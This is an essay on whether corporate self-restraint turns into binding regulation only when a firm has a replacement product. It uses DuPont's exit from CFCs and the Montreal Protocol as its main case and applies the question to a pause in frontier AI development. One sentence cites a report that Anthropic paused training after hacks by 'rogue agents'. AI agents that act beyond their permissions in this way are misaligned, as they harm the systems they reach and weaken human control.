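# Do Firms Need a Replacement Product Before Their Self-Restraint Becomes Regulation? Lessons from CFCs for an AI Pause

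## What does it mean to say that a firm needs a replacement product?

Companies sometimes stop selling a harmful product before any law requires it, and governments sometimes go on to impose the same limit on their competitors. A common explanation of the cases where regulation followed is that the companies had a replacement to sell. A company that pauses its work on advanced artificial intelligence has no replacement, so on this view its pause may be admirable but will not lead to a law.

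Self-restraint means a firm's decision to stop, delay or limit a profitable activity before any law requires it. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or treaty duty that covers the firm's competitors too and carries penalties. A replacement product is something the firm can sell to the same customers in place of what it gives up.

The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which are stable, non-toxic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They were used in refrigerators from 1928 and later in spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, destroying the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The largest producer was the American company DuPont, with more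 than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production and consumption, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban. The big chemical firms first opposed a binding ozone treaty and later supported one (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). DuPont went further and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It had other refrigerants to offer, and the summary of INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school teaching case, credits both innovation, which "created the alternative", and cooperation between companies and governments.

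Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, which the company then sells access to. A "pause" can mean a training pause, in which the company delays or stops work on its next model but keeps selling its existing ones, or a release hold, in which it keeps a finished model from general sale, perhaps giving access to a few selected customers. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a training pause of at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). By 2026 developers were taking up the idea themselves. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and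 later paused some of its own training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

People cite the CFC phase-out both for and against the idea that AI development could be restrained. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body that would halt unchecked advanced AI development, cites the world's shift from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent. Under a post by Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected that ozone was a poor guide to AI because it was an exceptionally easy problem, with a concentrated industry, few plants and easy technological substitution. Another answered that AI is also a concentrated industry, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country. Both could be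 right, since an industry can be concentrated and still have nothing to switch to. The disagreement is then about whether concentration or easy substitution made the 1987 agreement on CFCs possible.

### Taking the claim apart

The statement that a firm needs a replacement product combines three claims, and each could be false while the others are true. The first is that no company gives up a profitable product unless it has something else to sell. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* comes close to this when it says that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The second is that even if a company does hold back at a loss, legislators won't require others to do the same unless the industry has something to move to. The third is that an AI developer that pauses has no replacement.

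That last statement is not obvious. In a training pause, a developer gives up a model that doesn't exist yet and keeps selling its current ones. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* defends a pause that would work this way for the whole industry. It would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models but allow chips that only run approved ones. DuPont was in a different position because the harmful product was the one it already sold. Whether last year's model counts as a replacement for next year's depends on what customers would pay for it if no company may sell a newer one.

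The definition also specifies whose replacement it is. Electronics manufacturers used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont planned to sell them a substitute. Instead of waiting for it, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that need no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, as Maxwell and Briscoe report. An alternative like this makes it easier for a government to pass a ban, since the ban hurts fewer people, but it gives the producer no reason to want one.

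A conditional promise to stop doesn't count as self-restraint. In 1975, DuPont officials pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The company's chairman still stood by that commitment in a March 1988 letter to senators, which is quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile account from the environmental group Greenpeace. The pledge cost DuPont nothing in those thirteen years. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar remarks, saying they would stop if the others did, according to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Lobbying for a limit on everybody isn't self-restraint either, though it may matter more. Maxwell and Briscoe treat DuPont's decision to support international regulation as the critical moment in the controversy, and the company had not yet given up any sales when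 it made that decision.

A related explanation is that self-restraint depends on how much there is to lose, whether or not a replacement exists. In December 2024, scientists urged colleagues never to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made this moratorium hold, including that no commercial capital had flowed into the work. For AI, this explanation and the replacement explanation give the same pessimistic forecast. Their forecasts would differ for a firm with a lot to lose and a good replacement, but DuPont isn't a clean case of that. Its main CFCs had not been highly profitable since the late 1970s. It had both a new line in prospect and little to lose from the old one, so its history alone can't show how much each factor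 mattered.

### Four grades of readiness

Much of the quarrel over whether DuPont "had" a replacement comes from the word "available". A product can be:

- known in the laboratory, so that chemists can make it and expect it to do the job;
- tested, so that its makers know whether it is safe and whether it works in customers' equipment;
- producible at scale, in the quantities that the market would take;
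- saleable at a profit, so that customers will pay more than it costs to make.

The chemistry of CFCs shows how far apart these can be. The obvious candidates were similar in structure to CFCs but had less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon with no chlorine to attack ozone. Dugoua traces the earliest patents on these two families to the 1930s, so the replacements had existed at the laboratory grade for half a century when governments met in Montreal. Chemists still had to learn how toxic many of them were and how they would behave in the atmosphere, and manufacturers had to redesign equipment and find a cheap way to produce in bulk. By Maxwell and Briscoe's account, that required hundreds of millions of dollars in capital investment for each substitute.

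Distinguishing degrees of readiness resolves part of the dispute over CFCs. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, tells the ozone story under the heading "Technology enabled political action" and points out that DuPont identified one compound, HFC-134a, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) that alternatives were not "known and ready to go" and that the threat of deep cuts drove the work on them. Both can be right about readiness, since DuPont could patent a process for making the compound before anyone could use it in a car's air conditioner. But clearer terms won't settle whether technology made regulation possible, as Dialogue Earth's heading says, or the threat of regulation drove the technology, as Parson argues.

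The grades don't form a simple ranking, because a compound can be ready for some customers and useless to others. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production before the treaty, which puts it at the third grade, but its toxicity severely limited its uses outside foams.

Profitability is an awkward test of whether a replacement is ready. Manufacturers dropped their research on substitutes around 1981 because they estimated that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no regulation was in sight. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that governments had to create a market for the more expensive chemicals. DuPont's replacement was therefore unprofitable without a binding rule but promising with one. If a replacement had to be profitable before any rule existed, DuPont would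 not have had one, and the main example used to support the claim that firms need a replacement would instead refute it. The sensible reading is that, when the firm holds back, its replacement must be tested, producible at scale, and saleable in the market the firm expects the rule to create.

Loosening the requirement further, so that a replacement only has to be on the way, would better fit the record of 1986, when the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. But it would remove most of the claim's content, because almost any firm, including a paused AI developer, can expect to have something to sell in five years.

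### Necessary, sufficient, or only helpful

To say that a firm needs a replacement product is to say that its self-restraint won't become law unless it has a replacement ready. One clear case in which a firm held back without a replacement, and a binding rule followed because it did, would refute this claim. No number of cases like DuPont's can prove it, because they only show that a replacement and a rule occurred together. The informative cases are therefore those in which the firm had no replacement ready.

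A replacement product is a sufficient condition if a firm's self-restraint always becomes regulation when the firm has one. A single firm that had a ready replacement and held back, while its competitors legally went on as before, would refute this claim. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency explicitly, but people assume it whenever they suggest that regulation would follow if only AI companies had a safer product to sell.

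Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were the factors behind the treaty and that "all were necessary". One case can't show that, because they have no comparable case in which one of the factors was missing. Economic incentives also include more than a replacement product. Maxwell and Briscoe count thin margins and overcapacity in the old business among them, so a firm might have an incentive to welcome a rule without having anything new to sell.

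The weaker claim is that having a replacement product makes a firm's self-restraint more likely to become regulation. No single case can refute this. Testing it would require comparing how often regulation followed self-restraint with and without a replacement, and the known cases are few and poorly selected because people tend to write histories of restraint that worked.

A test of any of these versions can mislead for two reasons. First, regulation can take years. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty, so the absence of a law a few months after an AI developer's pause is weak evidence. Second, a pause can fail to become law for reasons unrelated to a replacement product. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses the objection that a government which restrains its own AI industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program. If a pause in California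 fails to become law because Washington fears losing that leadership to China, the lack of a replacement was not the cause.

### Three relations between restraint and rule

Suppose a paint maker stops using a solvent that no regulator has listed. Its restraint causes regulation if it leads reporters to ask why other paint makers still use the solvent, and their questions lead a legislator who had never heard of it to write a bill that passes.

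Suppose a parliament already plans to ban lead fishing weights in ten years. The largest manufacturer stops making them at once, anglers cope, and a parliamentary committee shortens the ten years to three. The firm's restraint sped up a ban that was coming anyway. It could also have made the ban stricter, if the committee had removed an exemption that no longer seemed necessary.

Suppose a toy maker's lawyers tell it that a ban on a plastic additive has the votes to pass in January. The company clears its shelves in October and issues a press release. As with the paint, the restraint comes before the law, but here the company is only anticipating a rule that would have had the same text and date anyway.

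Dates alone can't distinguish these cases, because the order of events is the same in all of them. The test is what the government would have done if the firm had kept selling. The evidence for that is indirect: whether a draft existed before the firm acted, whether the text or the deadline changed afterwards, and whether lawmakers cited the firm when they voted.

Contemporaries disagreed about how much DuPont's exit from CFCs mattered. It came six months after governments signed the 1987 treaty, so it can't have caused it. Mike Harris of ICI, a British competitor, saw no major shift in the announcement because it had been "quite clear" that CFCs would eventually disappear. On that view, DuPont only anticipated the outcome. Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, called the exit an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon, and such a signal speeds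 up regulation. Both may have been right, since the end of CFCs could have been certain while its date was still open. Maxwell and Briscoe count the industry's position as critical to the tightening of the treaty in 1990.

A counterexample must therefore be a case where a firm without a replacement product holds back, and its restraint causes, speeds up or tightens regulation. If the law was coming regardless, the restraint contributed nothing and the case doesn't count against the claim. The LessWrong post describes a possible counterexample. Its author expects that if Anthropic halted capabilities work for three months, this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow and show politicians that regulation is urgent. The pause would work through alarm and rivals' earlier promises, without a replacement product. The author calls the scenario highly speculative, and it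 is, but if it came true, the necessity claim would be false.

A firm may also restrain itself to prevent regulation. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, thinks the September 2026 appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development could be an effort to preempt government regulation while pressure for it is mounting. DuPont's history shows a trace of the same motive. Its environmental manager believed in 1986 that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry took decisive action to prevent it, and the company preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a faster phase-out under American law. A firm with this motive might have an excellent replacement and publicly hold back, in the hope of a weaker law or none.

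## Why would having a replacement make a firm favour binding rules?

Whether a firm hopes for a law or tries to head one off depends largely on what it would earn under that law. Three profits matter:

- O (old) is what the firm earns while everybody, itself included, goes on selling the old product.
- S (stopping alone) is what it earns if it stops and its rivals don't. Its only income is then whatever the replacement brings in while customers can still buy the original elsewhere.
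- R (rule) is what the replacement brings in when a binding rule stops everybody from selling the original.

Stopping alone pays if S is greater than O, and a rule pays if R is greater than O. A rule can pay when stopping alone doesn't, because customers usually bear little of the harm. A driver whose air conditioner leaks CFCs shares the damage to the ozone layer with everyone on earth, so she has almost no reason to pay extra for a refrigerant that does none. While the cheap original is on sale, few customers will buy a more expensive replacement that does the same job. S can exceed O when customers do care about the harm, as many buyers of spray cans did in the 1970s, but this is less common.

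In an invented example, a firm's old product earns 10 a year. Its replacement would earn 25 if every firm had to switch, because few companies can make it and they could charge more. It would earn nothing while rivals still sold the original. Stopping alone would therefore lose the firm 10 a year, while a ban on the old product would gain it 15. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's reasoning in much these terms.

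In this example, a firm with an excellent replacement has strong reasons to want a ban but not to stop selling the old product before one. Its best plan is to keep selling the old product, collect its 10 and lobby for the ban. So a replacement explains support for a rule much better than it explains self-restraint, and a firm that stops first must have some other reason.

One such reason is that stopping might make the ban more likely. Suppose the firm puts the chance of a ban at 30% if it goes on selling. Its expected profit is then 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10, or 14.5. If it stops for good, it earns 25 with a ban and nothing without one, so stopping has the higher expected profit only if it raises the chance of a ban above 58%. If a ban is already 90% likely, stopping must raise the chance above 94%. In both cases, the firm's exit must cut the chance of no ban by more than 40%, which is O divided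 by R. The firm gives up little by going first when the old product earns little or when the ban is nearly certain. In the second case, its exit also can't raise the chance of a ban by much.

The firm can reduce its loss further by setting the phase-out for some years ahead. It keeps earning its 10 until then and still sends regulators and customers much the same message. DuPont announced a plan for this kind of phase-out in 1988.

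### The same sum without a replacement

Without the replacement, both S and R fall to zero. The firm loses 10 whether it stops alone or the government bans the product, so it will fight a ban. But it may still want some kind of rule.

The most familiar reason for a firm to support a binding rule is fear of a stricter one. Suppose a mild rule would leave the firm 6 of its 10 units of profit, and a total ban would leave it nothing. If the firm thinks a ban is more than 40% likely without the mild rule, it does better to accept the mild rule. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call this "strategic" support. They call support "sincere" when the rule would raise a firm's profits, for instance because the firm has invested in a substitute technology.

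Vormedal and Meckling's main example is the American bill of 2009 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The power company Duke Energy generated nearly 70% of its electricity from coal, yet it joined the business group whose draft became the model for the bill. American Electric Power, at 84% coal, also came to support a cap. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced that it would regulate these gases itself if Congress failed to act, and the companies preferred a cap with generous free permits. They opposed any auction of permits, and some supporters stayed in trade associations that worked against the bill. Exelon, which was over 90% nuclear, expected the scheme to bring it a net gain equal to 36% of its operating income, so its support was sincere. Vormedal and Meckling infer sincerity from each company's assets and conduct, which is reasonable but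 leaves room for judgement. They expect strategic support to be less durable, since it can turn back into opposition when the political threat recedes. The 2009 bill failed in the Senate, so it can't show that strategic support is enough to get a law passed.

Liability can lead a firm to stop selling the old product without a replacement or a rule. If the firm expects courts to award damages of 12 a year against the old product, O falls from 10 to −2, so the firm does better by stopping alone and earning zero. It might still ask for a rule if the statute shielded companies that complied with it from lawsuits, because it could then keep selling a restricted version of the product at a profit.

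A firm may also restrain itself only in part, by taking a costly precaution that its rivals skip. Suppose it earns 6 while rivals undercut it and 8 if everyone must take the same precaution. It would still prefer its original 10, but if conscience, a public promise or its own country's law holds it to the precaution, it can earn only 6 or 8, so it will lobby for the rule. Vormedal and Meckling recount that German carmakers did this in the 1980s, pressing for Europe-wide rules on the same emissions once Germany required catalytic converters. In such cases, the restraint gives the firm an interest in a rule even without a new product.

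Finally, a limit on everyone's output can raise the price of the old product. If the firm sells half as much at two and a half times the margin, its profit rises from 10 to 12.5. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont's executives saw this in the CFC phase-out, and quotes a DuPont manager as saying that chemical companies "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall tax on part of the gain.

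A firm with nothing new to sell can therefore favour a cap, a mild standard or a shared precaution. But liability aside, a firm has a commercial reason to favour a complete ban on its main product only if it has a replacement to sell.

### Regulators, customers and rivals

So far the replacement has mattered only through the firm's own profits. It also changes what other people are willing to do.

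Regulators hesitate to demand what industry may be unable to deliver. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives two contrasting examples from California. The state adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then rolled the schedule back several times because few vehicles that met them were commercially feasible. For gasoline, the state's air regulator relied on oil refiners to show whether cleaner fuels would be cost-effective. In June 1991 the refiner Unocal presented research indicating that changes to certain properties of gasoline could cut emissions fairly cheaply. By November the regulator had adopted standards that overlapped with key parts of a patent that Unocal had applied for but not disclosed to anyone in the proceeding. Courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

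Unocal got its rule without giving up any sales, which suggests that proof of feasibility matters more than self-restraint. An independent laboratory or a foreign competitor could supply the same proof. A firm's exit from the old product might still help, because a company that stakes revenue on a substitute is more believable than one that only presents a study. The EPA's head saw DuPont's exit this way.

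A firm that signals a replacement is feasible can also prompt demands for stricter rules than it wants. After the chemical industry conceded that it could develop CFC substitutes within five years, the EPA and environmental groups pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years, whereas DuPont had wanted twenty to thirty.

Customers who depend on the old product can block a rule even when its makers accept it. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*, a study of public political activity on climate in the United States, found that most corporate opposition to climate action came from outside the highest-emitting industries, much of it from firms that bought carbon-intensive inputs or sold to heavy emitters. This resistance was weak for CFCs because the chemical made up a tiny part of the price of its users' products. If a refrigerator costs $500 and holds $2 of refrigerant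 (again invented figures), a substitute at eight times the price adds $14, or less than 3%. Users worried more that their existing equipment would become obsolete, and they wanted a transition slow enough to prevent that. A replacement removes most of that objection if it works in existing machines, but may remove very little if it needs new ones.

A replacement also splits the industry. When every producer tells legislators that a rule would be ruinous, legislators find it hard to judge the claim. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then broke ranks by lobbying for stricter efficiency standards, which annoyed its competitor Maytag. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and the firms that stand to profit coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and advise regulators to look for them.

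Rivals can see the motive, though, and it makes them wary. When DuPont came out for international limits in 1986, European producers feared it had done so because of a technical breakthrough. They accepted only limits that left room for some growth in output.

An industry can split over regulation because some firms have an advantage other than a replacement product. According to Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the aluminium maker Alcoa was among the most vocal supporters of the 2009 climate bill, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. Both sold aluminium, but Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting, and Noranda's only smelter ran on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

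### Testing the theory

Puller builds a mathematical model and solves it for chosen parameter values. In the model, a regulator announces a standard, firms do research that lowers the cost of meeting it, the regulator revises the standard in light of the results, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm's research encourages the regulator to tighten the standard, which hurts the firm by raising its own costs (the ratchet effect) but helps it by raising its rivals' costs.

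In Puller's simulation, a monopolist does no research, because innovating would only lead to a stricter standard. The regulator then sets a standard that removes 77% of the harm per unit sold, compared with 90% if it could commit to its first standard. With two competing firms, the figures are 97% and 98%, so the regulator loses little by being unable to commit. Each firm does research because its rival could otherwise use a stricter standard against it.

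Two of Puller's variations on his model bear on replacements. In the first, if 80% of one firm's technology leaks to the other, neither does any research and the standard falls to 90%. A firm therefore has little reason to want a strict rule if rivals can easily copy its replacement. In the second, he makes compliance increasingly expensive for one of the firms. Over a middle range of costs, the regulator sets a very strict standard and drives the weaker firm out. Beyond that range, the regulator sets no rule at all, because a rule would leave the market to a single company. American energy officials had a similar worry in 1998, when they feared antitrust problems if they set refrigerator standards at the level of the most efficient firm. A firm can apparently be too far ahead of its rivals to get the rule it wants. Puller warns that such results depend on the equations he chose, and he calls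 for empirical tests that he did not run.

In Kennard's basic model, two firms sell the same good, and a rule that raises both firms' costs helps firm 1 only if it raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. This is because firm 1's own cost has twice the weight of its rival's in the standard formula for its profit, (a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9, where a is the size of the market and c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' costs per unit.

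If a is 10 and neither firm has any costs, each earns 11.1. A rule that adds 1 to the rival's unit cost and 0.25 to firm 1's raises firm 1's profit to about 12.3. If the rule instead adds 0.5 to firm 1's cost, its profit stays the same, and if it adds 0.75, its profit falls to about 10. Firm 1 therefore gains only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. If two exempt foreign firms also sold in the same market, the rule would have to raise the domestic rival's cost by more than four times as much as firm 1's.

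She tested the idea on the 2009 climate bill, using data on publicly traded American companies. She counted a company as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. As a proxy for its rivals' costs, she used the share of competitors in its industry that were located in coal-dependent areas. Companies whose rivals were one standard deviation above average on this measure were about 70% more likely to lobby in favour, an increase of roughly half a percentage point on a base rate of 0.8%. How much coal a company's own area used made no significant difference.

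Kennard describes the estimates as "purely correlational". They also concern costs that depend on location, so they support the general claim that firms back rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, but don't isolate the effect of having a new product to sell.

Research on pesticides comes closer to that. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide whose patent Syngenta had once held. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit*, argues that this was ordinary commercial behaviour. When a patent expires, generic makers enter and the inventor's profit shrinks. A ban on the old product then clears the market for the inventor's newer, patented one. In the terms used above, O has collapsed but R has not.

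Perlman studied changes between 1996 and 2015 in American tolerances, the limits on how much of a pesticide may remain on food. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, according to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019). Companies' petitions to the regulator showed that they lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products, and testimony to Congress showed that the same companies had pushed for procedures that made it easier to remove old products in bulk. Companies can also supply or withhold safety data to get the result they want, so an inventor may only need to stop defending its old pesticide to have it restricted.

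Her later book, *Regulating Risk*, extends the argument to medicines and industrial chemicals. All but one of the drug companies' requests to ban their own medicines concerned a drug that had lost its patent or was about to, and for which the company had a newer patented substitute. This is the most direct evidence that a replacement and a request for a ban go together. But the evidence covers only companies that made requests, so we can't tell from it how many had a newer drug and didn't request a ban.

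Some of the pesticides in Perlman's study were products that the companies had already discontinued, so the pattern includes firms that stopped first and sought a rule afterwards. But a firm gives up little when it drops a product that generic makers sell cheaply. Giving up its main source of income is different, and neither Perlman nor Kennard studied a company that did so. Kennard's data include thousands of companies that never lobbied for the climate bill, but she measures lobbying, and the bill never became law. Nobody in this literature has compared how often rules followed costly restraint by firms with and without a replacement.

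## What did DuPont have to sell when it gave up CFCs?

DuPont gave up a product that it could still legally sell, but CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year in the late 1980s, roughly 2% of the company's revenue.

CFCs were also a poor business. After American spray-can makers abandoned them in the 1970s, DuPont and its US competitors had more factory capacity than customers, and for over ten years their prices rose no faster than inflation, Maxwell and Briscoe report. European governments rejected similar restrictions, so producers such as ICI kept their aerosol trade, and the Americans lost an estimated fifth of the world market. DuPont's profit from continuing as before, the O of the earlier example, was therefore low. Its profit from stopping alone (S) or under a ban (R) depended on its replacements, whose prospects changed considerably between 1975 and 1990.

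### The pledge and the abandoned research, 1975–1985

In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if there was "reputable evidence" of a health hazard. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*.

DuPont had almost nothing to sell in place of CFCs. When federal agencies proposed to end most aerosol uses of CFCs, a spokesman complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. Spray-can makers didn't need DuPont to develop a replacement, because cheap hydrocarbon propellants and simple pumps worked.

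DuPont spent some $70 million looking for replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and published its findings in 1980. Several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and had the right physical properties for some uses of CFCs, though not all. But Maxwell and Briscoe say that every candidate DuPont's scientists had identified by then was either too toxic or too costly. All the replacements except HCFC-22 were laboratory grade in 1980.

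DuPont then stopped paying for the research. In 1980 the EPA had proposed extending its limits from spray cans to other uses, citing a National Academy of Sciences forecast that the world would lose 16% of its ozone. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. By 1983 the academy had cut its forecast to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Neither R nor S was worth much without the prospect of a ban.

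### Support for a limit, 1986–1987

DuPont had done little new chemistry when it changed its position in 1986, but the evidence on ozone and the likelihood of regulation had changed. In 1985 British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, worked out what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

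In September 1986 DuPont published a position statement supporting an international agreement to limit CFC emissions, though it still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. It wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives to commercialise replacements, and that with such incentives producers could introduce them in volume in "roughly five years". DuPont needed that time to finish toxicity tests, build factories and let customers change their equipment. By its account, most of its replacements had not yet passed the second grade. The exception was again HCFC-22 (which DuPont then called CFC-22), which could take over more of the refrigeration market if manufacturers redesigned their machines.

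Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont expected a freeze on CFC production to push customers towards the replacements, even if governments never went beyond a freeze, because a manufacturer whose market is growing won't keep using a refrigerant whose supply can't grow. Outsiders might have suspected the company of merely trying to prop up the price of a weak product.

In March 1987, six months before the treaty, the US Department of Commerce did not accept that 134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, would be available. The questions its officials drew up for a meeting of the president's Domestic Policy Council are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), a scanned folder of White House papers. The officials complained that the EPA's whole plan was "precariously based on the appearance of 134a", a "mysterious substance" from an unknown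 source. The EPA had apparently told them that the source was not one of the five known producers. Commerce was defending industry against the EPA, so its scepticism was partly tactical.

Estimates of the price varied too. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a panel of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 put the cost of making the new chemicals at three to five times that of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Andersen himself devised the panel at the EPA and chose experts who could out-argue the opponents of regulation, so its estimate may be low. Maxwell and Briscoe report a projected selling price of five to ten times that of the main CFCs, or $6.50 to $17.50 a kilogram at the panel's prices. Some of the gap may be profit margin, since the panel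 estimated production cost rather than selling price.

A trade article from mid-1987 reported that DuPont had ruled out some of the possible replacements it already had because they were too toxic. A lawyer read the article aloud at the McDonald's libel trial in London (McSpotlight, *Day 011*, trial transcript, 1994).

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had contributed its support for a limit and its five-year estimate, but no self-restraint, since its exit was six months away. The limit it supported was also weaker than the one governments agreed. DuPont publicly held that the science justified a cap but no immediate cut, while the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, had in February dismissed a proposed cut of only 20% as "totally unacceptable".

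### The refusal and the reversal, February–March 1988

On 22 February 1988, three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to honour its pledge from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the pledge in his reply on 4 March, but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that nobody had a measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone.

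On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, published such measurements. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. Maxwell and Briscoe don't say whether he had warned Heckert about the findings.

McFarland and Steed immediately recommended cutting back production, and management agreed within a week. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again, this time promising "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs. He gave no date, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* pointed out that day. The company now calculated that even if the treaty took full effect in half the time, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century.

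DuPont had the same replacements on 4 March, when it refused to stop making CFCs, as on 24 March, when it agreed to. The replacements may have influenced the decision, but they can't explain its timing. The new measurements can, because they met the condition in DuPont's pledge, or came close enough that denying it would have been embarrassing. They also made a stricter treaty more likely, and DuPont's managers knew it. A firm loses little by going first when a ban is nearly certain, as calculated earlier.

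DuPont had a third reason to hurry. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. A company with no replacement to sell could have the same motive, although a manager there might argue less forcefully for withdrawing.

### What was ready in March 1988

DuPont had already introduced a new agent for blowing the foam in food packaging and some new solvents for cleaning electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. But it still had no replacement for refrigeration, which it hoped to have within five years. The company warned that if replacements weren't ready in time, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes.

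The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* called the phase-out a "high-risk race against time". HFC-134a, the compound that had puzzled the Commerce Department, was the main hope for replacing CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. But eight years after DuPont patented a way to make it, it still had to pass safety tests that the company expected to take at least five years. Steed said that "there aren't any guarantees", because a slight change to such a compound can make it far more toxic. DuPont had recently found, partway through a two-year test, that a promising substitute for its electronics solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

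| Use of CFCs | Leading replacement in March 1988 | Grade reached | Likely seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans outside the US | Hydrocarbon propellants | Saleable at a profit, and standard in the US | Mostly firms outside the CFC industry |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 | Producible at scale | DuPont and other CFC makers |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a | Known in the laboratory, safety tests unfinished | DuPont, in a race with ICI and others |
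| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaning | Demonstrated by AT&T in January 1988 | Electronics firms and their suppliers |

DuPont had a ready replacement for foam packaging and perhaps for some other uses. It had none for refrigerators and car air conditioners, which were part of a market that used about 40% of American CFCs. Anyone who claims that a firm needs a ready replacement has to explain how DuPont gave up CFCs without one for these products.

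The best explanation is that DuPont had promised less than it seemed to. Its pledge had no end date, so it could keep selling CFCs until HFC-134a was ready, and take longer if the tests went badly. The pledge was public and breaking it would have been damaging, but DuPont gave up no sales in March 1988. A company that stopped selling at once would have needed a replacement much sooner.

### Did the exit tighten the rules?

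Rules on CFCs were already advancing when DuPont made its announcement. Congress was considering a bill that would have taken American cuts beyond those in the treaty. A Senate aide called DuPont's news "the last nail in the coffin for CFCs", which suggests the aide thought CFCs were already headed for elimination.

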